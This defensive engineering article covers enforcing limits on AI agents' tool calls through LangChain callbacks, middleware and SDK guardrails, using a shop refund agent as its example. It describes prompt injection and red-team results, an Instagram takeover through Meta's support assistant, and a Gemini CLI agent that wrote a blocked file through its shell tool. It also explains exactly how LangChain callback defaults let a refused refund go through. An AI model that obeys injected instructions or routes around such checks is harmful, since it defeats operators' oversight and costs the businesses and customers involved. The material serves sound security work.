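# Callback, middleware and guardrail hooks as enforcement points for agent tool calls

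## What happens in a tool call, and what a reference monitor requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop with ordinary functions, called tools, such as a database search or a payment. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and other code runs the function. Developers often build agents on a framework that supplies this loop, such as LangChain, its companion library LangGraph, or OpenAI's Agents SDK.

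Each framework lets developers run their own code at set points in the loop, called hooks. LangChain's *Custom middleware*, the guide to one family of hooks, suggests using them for logging, validation, retries and caching. A hook is also an obvious place to enforce a rule, since code that runs just before a payment can refuse it. That refusal may not be reliable, because some payments may bypass the hook, and the hook usually runs in the same process as the code it is meant to control. Security engineers have had a standard for such checks since 1972, called the reference monitor. A reference monitor must run on every access, be impossible for the code it controls to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

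An online shop's support agent, for example, has three tools. `look_up_order` reads an order, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. Refunds over $200 need a person's approval, and total refunds may not exceed $1,000 a day. Checking the first rule requires only the `amount` argument of the current call, but checking the second also requires the total the agent has refunded since midnight, including in conversations with other customers.

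### The path of one tool call

Suppose a customer writes that a $180 lamp arrived broken. The application sends the model this message and a definition of each tool, which includes its name, a description, and a schema specifying its arguments and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model's reply contains a function name, the arguments as text in JSON format, and a `call_id` that later links the result to the request. Here the name is `issue_refund` and the arguments are order A-1041 and 180. No money has moved yet, because the application has only received text and does not have to act on it. A reply can also contain several calls, and OpenAI recommends that developers assume it does, so the application may receive two refund requests at once.

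Next, framework code called the dispatcher receives the tool call, finds the function and runs it. In some of OpenAI's sample code, the dispatcher is a few lines long, with a branch for each known name and an error for any other. LangGraph's dispatcher is a class called ToolNode. LangChain's *ToolNode* lists a `tools_by_name` property for looking up the function. LangChain's *tool node*, the page on the surrounding module, explains that the standard `create_agent` function uses the class internally, so a developer may depend on ToolNode without having heard of it.

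Besides the arguments the model supplies, ToolNode can pass a function other data, such as the current state of the conversation. OpenAI similarly advises leaving the order number out of the tool's parameters and adding it in code if the application already knows it. The shop's agent does not follow this advice. Its model writes both the order number and the amount, so a hook has to treat both as untrusted.

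The schema check comes next. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema; without it, conformity is only best effort. On the application side, LangChain documents an error that ToolNode raises when a call's arguments are invalid. A schema check catches a missing order number or an amount written as a word. It lets through a $5,000 refund because 5,000 is a valid number and no schema contains the total the shop has already paid out today.

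Next, `issue_refund` runs and sends a request to the shop's payment company, and the money moves. This change in the world is the effect the rule is about. After that, a hook can record the payment or raise an alarm, but it cannot take the payment back.

Finally, the function returns a value, and the application sends it to the model as text with the matching `call_id`. The model may then answer the customer or emit another call, perhaps to `send_email`. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes this loop in the Agents SDK, which continues until the model gives a final output or the run exceeds a set number of turns. The application must return a refusal to the model in the same way. According to *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, the monitor must report a refused effect, or the agent will carry on as if the effect had taken place. In the shop, the agent would then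 send an email promising the customer money that had not been sent.

### Where the hooks run

The frameworks place their hooks at different moments on this path, and the moment limits what a hook can do about a refund.

| Moment | LangChain and LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | What a hook can still do about the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | `before_agent`, `before_model` | Input guardrail on the agent | Stop the run; there is no refund call to inspect yet |
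| After the model's reply, before any tool runs | `after_model` | No guardrail at this moment | Change the call or end the run |
| Just before the function runs | `wrap_tool_call`, `on_tool_start` callback, wrapped tool | Input guardrail on the tool, human approval | Refuse this one call, if the hook can block |
| Just after the function returns | `wrap_tool_call`, wrapped tool | Output guardrail on the tool | Change the text that goes back to the model |
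| End of the run | `after_agent` | Output guardrail on the agent | Change or withhold the final answer |

Middleware is LangChain's name for code in the agent loop that can change, refuse or repeat a model call or tool call. Its `after_model` hook runs after the model replies and before any tool starts, and LangChain gives updating a tool call's parameters as an example use. The `wrap_tool_call` hook surrounds a single call. LangChain specifies that the wrapper receives the request and the function that executes the tool, and can run that function once, several times or never. If the wrapper never runs it, the refund does not go out by this route. A wrapped tool does much the same without the framework. The developer replaces the tool's function, often using a Python decorator, with one that checks first and then calls the original.

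A callback is a handler that LangChain notifies of events, such as the start of a tool. It is in principle a weaker enforcement point, because the notification does not stop what follows unless the handler has some way to abort it.

The Agents SDK calls these checks guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends tool guardrails for checking a function call's arguments or results, and human approval for pausing before side effects such as cancellations or shell commands. OpenAI also notes that an agent's output guardrails run only if that agent is the last in the workflow. Even then, they run too late to stop the lamp payment, which happened several steps earlier. LangGraph's equivalent of the approval pause is the interrupt, a call that saves the run's state and waits for an answer. Developers can place it at either of the two moments between the model's reply and the function.

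All this code normally runs in one operating-system process, which is a running program with its own memory and permissions. The model usually runs elsewhere, on a provider's servers, and exchanges only text with this process. The hook, the dispatcher and `issue_refund` share the same memory and user account, and all of them can reach the key to the payment company's service. The operating system does not isolate them from each other, so any other code in the process could in principle read or replace the hook. Text from the model cannot do that by itself, but a tool that runs model-written code could. OpenAI's guide includes a sample tool of this kind that executes arbitrary Python.

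### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's panel assumed that the attacker was a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine who could run programs on it. The panel proposed checking every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The hardware and software that carry out this check must meet three requirements.

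1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, nothing it reports is worth anything.
2. The system must always invoke it. Where the system suspends the check for some group of programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the second requirement or that it works correctly in every case.

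Under the second requirement, if the shop also runs a nightly script that pays out refunds without going through the hook, that script is part of the refund control, even if nobody planned it that way. The panel had little faith in penetration tests as a substitute for the third requirement. Such a test can reveal a flaw, but if the team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

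Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

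The same argument applies to a hook in an agent. Twenty lines that compare a refund with $200 are easy to verify, but they enforce the limit only if the dispatcher always calls them and nothing else in the process changes them. The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct and unaltered for a rule to hold. For an in-process hook, it includes the dispatcher, the rest of the framework and every library the program loads, so it is much larger than the hook.

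Anderson considered a secure query system feasible on an existing computer, provided that the designers built the check into it, the check covered every reference to the database, and users could only make queries. The shop's agent is close to this, because its model can request only a look-up, a refund or an email. If the agent had a tool that runs arbitrary code, it would fall under what Anderson called general programming, for which the panel thought no commercial system of the time could earn a security certificate. The query system's one remaining risk was a trap door hidden in its own code or in the software underneath, and an agent's imported libraries carry the same risk.

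A rule that exists only in the prompt ("never refund more than $200 without approval") is not a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model may not follow such a rule, injected text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify how a neural network will apply it. Moving the rule into code outside the model is necessary, but the paper found that it is not enough. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three coding agents that run on a developer's machine. In one of them, Gemini CLI, the file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder even in the most permissive mode, but this check covered only that tool. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file anyway through its shell tool, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

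### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

In 1975, three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The paper offers them as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look. Two of them matter most for hooks.

Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. It extends Anderson's second requirement to times that designers tend to forget, such as start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Stored decisions are suspect because the authority behind them may have changed. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the operating-system requests an agent's tools make, stores each decision and reuses it when the same request recurs in a run.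 This is reasonable for deciding whether a program may read a certain file, but it would fail for the shop's daily limit. A $180 refund is allowed when the day's total is $300 and forbidden when it is $900, even though the two calls may be identical.

Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because an error in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, while an error in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the shop's hook blocks only oversized calls to `issue_refund`, and a colleague later adds a tool that grants store credit, the new tool has no limit. A hook that allows only the tools on its list would refuse the new one until someone wrote a rule for it.

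The same principle applies when a check breaks. If the database with the day's refunds is down, the hook cannot compute the total. The hook fails closed if it refuses the refund and fails open if it allows the refund. LangChain's middleware guide advises developers not to let errors in middleware crash the agent, which is sensible for a logger. A refund check should follow that advice by catching the error and returning a refusal, because running the tool anyway would fail open.

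Of the other principles, economy of mechanism is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small. Separation of privilege, under which an action needs two keys held by different parties, is the idea behind requiring a person to approve refunds above $200 in the example.

### Decision point and enforcement point

A hook that refuses a refund does two jobs, which can be done in separate places. The decision point decides whether a call may go ahead. For the shop, this is a function that takes the call and the day's total and returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person". It judges each call by its actual arguments (per-call authorization), whereas a plain list of tools would only determine whether the agent may issue refunds at all. The enforcement point carries out the decision. In LangChain, this can be the wrapper that holds the function for executing the tool.

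The decision point and the enforcement point can fail independently. For example, the decision point may correctly return "refuse" while the enforcement point only logs the decision and lets the payment go through. For this reason, *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents' actions in advance, defines its enforcement point as a blocking hook, meaning the framework waits for the policy decision before it runs the tool. The hook is part of the framework, not the model's text, so a malicious instruction that persuades the model to request a refund does not bypass the check. The proposal lists LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback as one of its hook points, which assumes that the callback can block.

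A hook can enforce a decision made in another process. Where enforcement happens matters more than where the decision is made. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects a system can block. A hook at the dispatcher receives a refund as an order number and an amount, but it receives only declared tool calls and can't observe what a function does once it is running. *Kairos* criticizes monitors at this layer for this reason and places its own where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. *AgentBouncer* intercepts requests to the operating system before the kernel executes them, so it can block a harmful action inside a tool. At that level, however, a refund may look like any other connection to the payment company, which makes a $200 limit much harder to apply.

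## Writing the rule and naming what the hook must withstand

A hook needs the shop's refund rules as conditions that a program can evaluate. If the shop has already paid out `paid_today` dollars since midnight, the agent may issue a refund without a person's approval only when

`0 < amount <= 200` and `paid_today + amount <= 1000`.

The model supplies `amount`. The two limits and the running total must come from configuration and payment records that the model cannot write to. Otherwise, someone who misleads the model could change the limit along with the request. The order number must also be for an order that belongs to the customer in this conversation, a condition missing from the rules in English.

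How much anyone can rely on such a rule depends on what the hook must withstand. This may be a misled model, a developer's mistake in installing the hook, or untrusted code running in the hook's own process, and these test different parts of Anderson's standard.

### Three threats to a hook

A model is misled when text in its input leads it to request something it should not. The text may come from the customer, or from an email, web page or earlier tool result, in which case the attack is called prompt injection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes this attacker as someone who controls content and can influence which tool calls the model emits, but cannot modify the framework, the tools or the policy.

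The model can still choose any tool it has and write any argument. This makes the check harder for people to verify, because the rule must give the right answer for every value the model could produce, including values no customer would type. It also makes it harder to ensure that the check always runs if a second tool can produce the same effect, as the shell tool did in Gemini CLI. It doesn't threaten the hook's integrity as long as no tool can edit the hook or its policy.

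Models act on such text often enough to matter. In a benchmark of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented a forbidden action as a step the user's task required. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The test harness blocked any real effect. Recognizing a forgery does not reliably stop a model from acting on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models made a tool call after stating that the claim behind it was forged. In one fully logged run, 25 of 509 executions contained both the statement and the call in a single response. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not make the call once they had detected the forgery.

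A hook can fail without an attacker if a developer wires it up incorrectly. The rule may be correct, but the framework never calls it or calls it with nothing to enforce. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an example in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a library that checks agents' actions against a policy. If a developer adds the library to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, it allows every action, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The toolkit refuses a call when policy evaluation raises an error, but an empty policy doesn't raise one. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which every permitted action needs an explicit rule. Wiring mistakes mainly threaten the requirement that the system always invokes the check.

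Some wiring mistakes appear only for unusual arguments. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, Shaw's own system for applying one policy in four places: a wrapper inside the agent's process, a gateway in front of tool servers, a network proxy, and a hook in a coding agent. The test policy capped the number of search results at 100. When a request contained an enormous number, the wrapper, gateway, and proxy sent it to the decision point, which refused it. The coding agent's hook could not serialize integers of 2^53 or more, so it treated the error as oversized input and never sent the request to the decision point. If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. If it was set to fail open, the default, the hook returned no verdict and only increased a counter of missing evidence.

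An attacker could exploit this bug by misleading the model into writing one large number. The remedy is to make every error path block the call and to test the complete hook with unusual values. Shaw's 186 hand-written test cases missed the bug, but five of 1,360 generated cases exposed it.

Recording what the decision point received also helps. When Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests before they reached it, comparing outcomes exposed the fault in only 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the decision was the same without the arguments, and only a comparison with the original request showed that they were missing. A test for the shop should therefore confirm both that the decision function received order A-1041 and 180 and that it returned "allow".

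Untrusted code in the process, such as a compromised library or model-written code that a tool executes, is a different kind of threat. Because it can reach both the hook and the payment key, it breaks the tamper-proof requirement and, with it, the always-invoked requirement. Anderson likewise distinguished mistakes from attacks, noting that the controls in commercial systems of the time existed to contain accidents and errors, not to withstand a hostile programmer.

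Agent designs often explicitly exclude this third threat. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes the code that intercepts actions in its trusted computing base, and gives no guarantee for policies that authorize changes to the policy or to the state of the process. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language with a machine-checked enforcement core, and state that the Python boundary protecting it "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". A developer who adopts either design for an agent with a code-running tool must handle that tool separately.

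### Exposing a tool is not authorizing each use

An agent that has been given `issue_refund` still needs per-call authorization to pay a specific customer a specific amount for a specific order.

An attack on Instagram accounts in May 2026 shows the difference. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for taking over accounts through Meta's AI support assistant had been posted on Telegram. In a video the attackers released, someone asks the assistant to link an account to a new email address, and the assistant sends that address a one-time code for resetting the password. The Obama White House account was among those defaced. Meta did not comment on the video but announced that it had resolved the issue. The assistant was supposed to be able to link email addresses, which is an ordinary support task, but there was no check that the person asking owned the account.

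Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) attributes the failure to a rule that no one had implemented in software. A human support worker might have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Once the company replaced that worker with an agent, nothing downstream checked for this. Developers writing rules for an agent therefore need to ask what the staff who previously did the job would have refused, even if no manual mentions it.

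Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone with fewer privileges induces it to use its own. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that even when an agent holds a credential for a tool, the right principal must have authorized the specific action, within the intended scope and in the current context. An email call can match its schema even if the body contains customer data from another task.

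Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of common agent software to see whether it makes this per-call decision by default. The audit covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another framework for building agents), and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. For each, Mellafe Zuvic traced what happens after the model emits a call and looked for a deterministic check on the concrete argument values that would refuse the call if the check failed. None of them had such a check by default.

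- In LangChain's older agent loop and in LangGraph's ToolNode, the shared tool code commonly validates the arguments' shape, but no default step consults a policy about their values before the tool runs.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes the arguments on. If the name is unknown, the model receives a "tool not found" result, and the framework records no security event.
- Stripe's toolkit restricts agents to a fixed list of actions and relies on an API key with limited scope. Within those bounds, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and payment identifier that the model supplied.

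To confirm the finding in running code, Mellafe Zuvic defined real LangChain tools over a simulated merchant system and supplied a fixed tool call in place of a misled model's output. LangChain's normal dispatcher executed the call, which changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. A companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result.

The audit covers the defaults of particular versions, so later releases may differ. It does not cover Stripe's remote server, which may apply its own checks. Developers can still add a check to the frameworks, such as LangChain's middleware for human approval. Mellafe Zuvic reports a design that leaves authorization to whoever builds the agent, not a software vulnerability in the usual sense. It is safer for a developer who has not written a per-call rule to assume that the agent has none.

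### The ScopeGate procedure, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a remedy called ScopeGate, a decision procedure that takes a tool call, some trusted context and a policy, and returns "allow" or "deny" without using a language model. The operator must supply the policy. No part of it may change during the conversation or derive from model output, even indirectly.

Suppose the shop writes a ScopeGate policy that lists its three tools. For `issue_refund`, the policy allows refunds only on the signed-in customer's orders and caps them at $200. It also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment company recognize a repeated request and pay it only once. The model requests a $150 refund for order A-1041, the broken lamp. In another conversation, an injected instruction leads it to request $900 for the same order.

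1. **Scope.** ScopeGate denies any tool the policy does not list. Both calls name `issue_refund`, so both continue. A call to a newly added store-credit tool would end here.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value on its list of permitted values. A-1041 belongs to the customer, so both calls continue.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number from zero up to the ceiling. The $150 call passes. ScopeGate denies the $900 call and gives "money" as the reason.
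4. **Idempotency.** The trusted context must contain a key if the policy requires one. The $150 call passes if the shop's code has attached it. Since ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, that code must also reuse the same key when it retries a payment.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only a call that has passed every stage, so the $150 refund goes ahead. An error at any point also produces a denial.

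This covers much of the shop's rule. However, the shop wants a person to consider the $900 refund, and ScopeGate has no "ask a person" decision. The hook would have to send denials with the reason "money" to an approval gate.

The daily limit is harder to add because no stage of the published procedure keeps a running total. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on aggregates as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. The hook has to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the total is $800 and two $150 refunds arrive together, both checks may calculate $950 and allow the payment, and the shop ends the day at $1,100. *Agenra*'s core similarly deducts from a quota before the tool runs, and does not restore the quota if the tool fails, since the outcome may be unknown. Its formal results assume that calls arrive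 one at a time.

A list of permitted values can also be too broad for the task. A customer who complains about a lamp may have a second order for a chair, and both order numbers would pass ScopeGate's second stage. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such values trusted but unauthorized, and block them by comparing each sensitive argument with what the user intended. Legitimate tasks can fail this check when the system cannot trace or resolve a destination. Only 46.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded without human confirmation, compared with 93.3% with it. As *Kairos* points out, authorization often depends on an intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or deny must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. A third option, asking a person, is therefore worth including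 in the rule from the start.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attacks, including altered spellings and invisible characters in arguments, values of the wrong type, unusual amounts, changed tool names and missing idempotency keys. The final version allowed none of them. In a second test, an attacking model, GLM-5.2, received ScopeGate's reason for each denial and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate refused none of the ten legitimate calls in a separate set.

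These zeros depend on the attacks Mellafe Zuvic thought of and on a short run against one attacking model. A bug that the fixed attacks exposed in an earlier prototype is more instructive. Floating-point arithmetic uses a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results, and any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something is false. The prototype's check, "deny if the amount is greater than the ceiling", therefore let NaN through. The corrected check allows only a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so it denies NaN even if nobody anticipated it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a single comparison.

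### The Open Agent Passport contest

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for the same kind of check, with a signed record of each agent's permissions and limits. *Before the Tool Call*, the March 2026 paper that presents it, describes a larger test with human attackers. The vendor, APort Technologies, ran a public contest with a $5,000 prize for talking an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The policy engine made 4,437 decisions over 1,151 sessions. The paper's author, Uchi Uchibeke, founded APort.

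The contest had five levels, and the main comparison is between the lowest and the highest.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At the lowest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The other 586 reached the policy engine, which allowed 581 of them. Seven more successes came from an early period before APort had fully connected the engine. Because the policy stopped almost nothing, the 74.6% success rate is roughly the rate at which participants got the model to request a transfer.

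Both levels had the same hook and differed only in policy, so the fall from 74.6% to zero does not measure the benefit of installing a hook. A policy with a $0 limit should stop every transfer. The hook kept refusing transfers after participants had persuaded the model to request them, but this result does not show how the system performs under a policy like the shop's, which must allow a $150 refund while stopping a fraudulent one. Participants also chose their own levels and tended to use persuasion more than technical attacks.

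Speed is unlikely to be a problem for most tools. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, excluding network time from the agent. Evaluation on the agent's machine took 174 milliseconds because of Python subprocess overhead.

The specification has two limits that matter for the shop. Version 1.0 evaluates each call independently, so several small transfers can each stay under a cap but together exceed it. It also includes an "escalate" decision for human approval, but the reference implementation did not yet support that decision.

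Uchibeke argues that nobody can bypass the check, explicitly assuming that the framework calls the hook before every tool call and waits for the answer. The contest did not test that assumption across frameworks. It may not hold for LangChain, where the Open Agent Passport relies on callbacks, because Mellafe Zuvic's audit classifies these as a means of observation, not a mandatory veto.

### The best case for a hook in the same process

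A hook inside the agent's process has advantages against a misled model. It runs where the signed-in customer and the current conversation are already known, and it receives the model's request as typed arguments. In Shaw's comparison, the in-process wrapper had every argument and the tool's definition but not the network destination, while the proxy had the destination and the request body but not the tool's definition. The three alternatives to the wrapper also carried less information about the caller, because each fixed the authentication method for a whole deployment and none passed on a credential's expiry time.

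An in-process check can also be fast. Microsoft reports that its toolkit evaluates a policy in less than 0.1 milliseconds when everything runs in a single process. In Shaw's tests, where even the wrapper consulted a separate decision service, the median time was 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper, 54.7 for the proxy and 91.8 for the gateway.

Most importantly, an injected instruction cannot rewrite the hook's code. It can change the refund amount from 150 to 900, but it cannot change the 200 that the hook compares it with. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an external proxy for tool calls and claims it is tamper-proof because the enforcement layer runs in a separate process from the language model, so the agent cannot modify the rules. A hook in the application also runs in a separate process from a remotely hosted model, but it is more exposed than an external proxy to the application's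 other code.

This protection holds only if the hook treats arguments as data, never executes them, and keeps its policy out of reach of every tool, including a general file-writing tool. The decision should also come from ordinary code because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model acting as the monitor still receives text that the agent controls. The tool must also do what its arguments describe. If `issue_refund` adds a shipping refund after the hook has approved $200, the customer receives more than the limit.

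## LangChain callbacks: built to observe, sometimes used to block

A LangChain callback can stop a refund only by raising an exception. By default, LangChain logs the exception and runs the refund anyway. Because of this default, *Before the Tool Call*, which relies on callbacks for enforcement, conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which does not count them as a veto. Which is right depends on how the developer writes the handler, where they attach it, and whether the agent runs synchronously.

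### How LangChain notifies a handler

A handler is an object with one method for each event it responds to. LangChain's `BaseCallbackHandler` has methods for when a tool starts, finishes or fails, among many others. A developer registers a handler by putting it in the `callbacks` list, which most LangChain objects accept.

Before an agent runs a tool, LangChain collects the applicable handlers in a callback manager, which calls each handler's `on_tool_start` method. The method receives a description of the tool, the input as a string, the original arguments in a dictionary called `inputs`, and identifiers for this run and its parent run. LangChain recommends `inputs` over the string for code that needs the original values. The shop's handler can read `inputs["amount"]` instead of parsing the string.

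The manager discards whatever the method returns, so a handler can't refuse a call by returning `False` or change the amount by returning a new one. But the handler receives the `inputs` dictionary itself, so changing it in place might alter what the tool gets. LangChain doesn't document this as a way to edit arguments, and no rule should rely on it.

Each handler has switches that exclude it from groups of events. The name `ignore_agent` is misleading because that switch also excludes the handler from tool events. A developer who sets it to avoid messages about the agent also turns off the refund check.

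### A $900 refund with the default settings

Suppose the shop enforces its $200 limit with this handler:

```python
class RefundCheck(BaseCallbackHandler):
    def on_tool_start(self, serialized, input_str, *, inputs=None, **kwargs):
        if serialized["name"] == "issue_refund" and not 0 < inputs["amount"] <= 200:
            raise PermissionError("refund needs approval")
```

An injected instruction leads the model to request $900 for order A-1041. In a synchronous run, the following happens.

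1. The callback manager passes the event to a function called `handle_event`, which calls `RefundCheck.on_tool_start`.
2. The handler finds that 900 is over the limit and raises `PermissionError`.
3. `handle_event` catches the exception and logs a warning that begins "Error in RefundCheck.on_tool_start callback".
4. `handle_event` checks the handler's `raise_error` attribute. It is false, so the function moves on to the next handler.
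5. The manager reports no problem, `issue_refund` runs, and the shop pays $900.

The log now contains "refund needs approval", but the refund went through without approval. A developer who tests the handler by looking for this message would wrongly conclude that it works.

If the developer sets `raise_error = True` on the class, `handle_event` re-raises the exception in step 4, so `issue_refund` is never called and the shop pays nothing. The exception may then become an error message for the model or stop the whole run, depending on how the dispatcher handles tool errors. If the run stops and the same reply also contained a legitimate $150 refund, that payment may already have gone out, so the application should restart the run only if its refunds carry idempotency keys.

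An error in the check itself, such as a lost database connection, is handled the same way as a refusal. The hook therefore fails open by default and fails closed when `raise_error` is set, except when the error is a `NotImplementedError`, which Python code conventionally raises when a method has no implementation yet. `handle_event` has a separate branch for this error, which for tool events logs a warning without checking `raise_error`, so an unfinished method in the shop's policy code would let every refund through. Catching all errors inside the handler and raising a dedicated exception instead prevents this.

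LangChain's JavaScript guide, *Callbacks*, describes callbacks as useful for "logging, monitoring, streaming, and other tasks". The default makes sense for that purpose, because a support agent should not stop answering customers when its logging service is down.

These details come from version 0.3 of langchain-core, the package that contains the callback system. Version 0.3.86 is still the third most downloaded, according to pepy.tech's *langchain-core*. The 1.x code in Supermodel Tools' *handle_event()* handles exceptions the same way, including the branch for `NotImplementedError`, and the 1.x reference page, LangChain's *raise_error*, still lists the default as false. The current release is 1.8.4, from November 19, 2026. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows no change to callback error handling in 1.8.3 or 1.8.4. Because callback code changes between releases,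 a developer should test the installed version by replacing the payment function with a fake one, sending a $900 call, and checking that the fake function never runs.

### Coroutine handlers and concurrent handlers

Setting `raise_error` is not enough if the handler's method is a coroutine, a Python function declared with `async def` that can pause while waiting for something such as a network reply. Checks that consult a policy server are often coroutines.

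When synchronous code calls a coroutine, it gets back an object that has not run yet. `handle_event` collects these objects, calls the remaining handlers, and then runs the coroutines in a helper function. The helper catches any exception and logs it as "Error in callback coroutine" without checking `raise_error`. LangChain waits for the coroutine to finish, so the check runs in time and correctly refuses the call, but the helper only logs the refusal, and the $900 still goes out even with `raise_error` set.

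In an asynchronous run, LangChain awaits the coroutine directly and follows the `raise_error` setting. The same handler can therefore block refunds when the application starts the agent with `ainvoke`, the asynchronous method, but stop blocking them if someone switches to the synchronous `invoke`. A bug report on Good First Issue, a site that collects open issues from software projects, describes a similar difference with a custom tracing handler, which worked with `ainvoke` but only produced an error in the log with `invoke`.

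This affects the Open Agent Passport because APort's LangChain package is an asynchronous handler that raises a `GuardrailViolation` exception when the policy denies a call. In a synchronous run, LangChain's event code would log the exception and let the tool run. A developer using the package should start the agent asynchronously, confirm that the handler sets `raise_error`, and test a denied call.

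When an asynchronous run has several handlers, LangChain first runs those marked `run_inline` one after another, then starts the rest together. `run_inline` is false by default, so most handlers run concurrently. LangChain waits for them before running the tool, so they can still block it.

Splitting one rule across two handlers is dangerous. Suppose one handler checks the daily limit and another adds each new refund to the total. They have no fixed order, so the check may read the total before or after the addition. If the check raises an exception, the other handler keeps running and may add $900 that the shop never paid. Marking both handlers as inline gives them a fixed order, but the daily limit still needs a single handler, because checking the total and reserving the amount must be one step.

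The JavaScript version of LangChain can also run callbacks in the background unless the developer sets the environment variable `LANGCHAIN_CALLBACKS_BACKGROUND` to "false". A check that is still running when the tool starts cannot stop it.

### Which runs a handler reaches

An agent's run contains a nested run for each model call and tool call, and a tool may start another agent. Whether `RefundCheck` receives the refund event depends on where the developer attached it.

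- **Passed with the request**, as in `agent.invoke(question, config={"callbacks": [RefundCheck()]})`, the handler applies to the agent and to everything nested inside it, including `issue_refund`. It covers only this request. If a second entry point to the same agent, such as a chat widget, does not pass the handler, refunds made through it have no check.
- **Attached to the agent when the developer creates it**, the handler receives the agent's own events and does not extend to its tools. The refund never triggers it.
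- **Attached to the `issue_refund` tool**, the handler runs whenever LangChain runs that tool, whichever agent requested it. It does not cover the store-credit tool that a colleague adds later.

In LangChain, a nested run inherits handlers from the request but not those belonging to a single object, which explains the first two cases. LangChain's JavaScript guide states this rule, and the Python code follows it. When the callback manager creates a manager for a nested run, it copies only the handlers it has marked as inheritable.

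APort's quick start passes the handler to `initialize_agent`, an older LangChain function that builds an agent, and describes the result as enforcement on every tool call. But under LangChain's rule, a handler that belongs to the agent object does not extend to the agent's tools. Another APort page warns that tool callbacks "can be unreliable" in some agent setups and advises developers to test their flow. Passing the handler with each request is safer.

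Nested runs can also fail to inherit the request's settings. Python code normally passes these settings through a context variable, which follows the flow of execution without appearing in every function call. According to LangChain's *manager*, the 1.x reference for this module, a nested run merges its own settings with the inherited ones, so adding a logger to a tool does not remove the refund check. On Python 3.10 and earlier, however, LangChain cannot pass the settings automatically in asynchronous code. LangChain dropped support for Python 3.10 in langchain-core 1.8, but older installations still have this gap unless developers pass the settings by hand. There may be other gaps. CodSpeed's *fix(core): ensure tool callbacks fire when tools run inside Runnables*, a performance report on a proposed change to LangChain, concerns tools that run inside other LangChain components.

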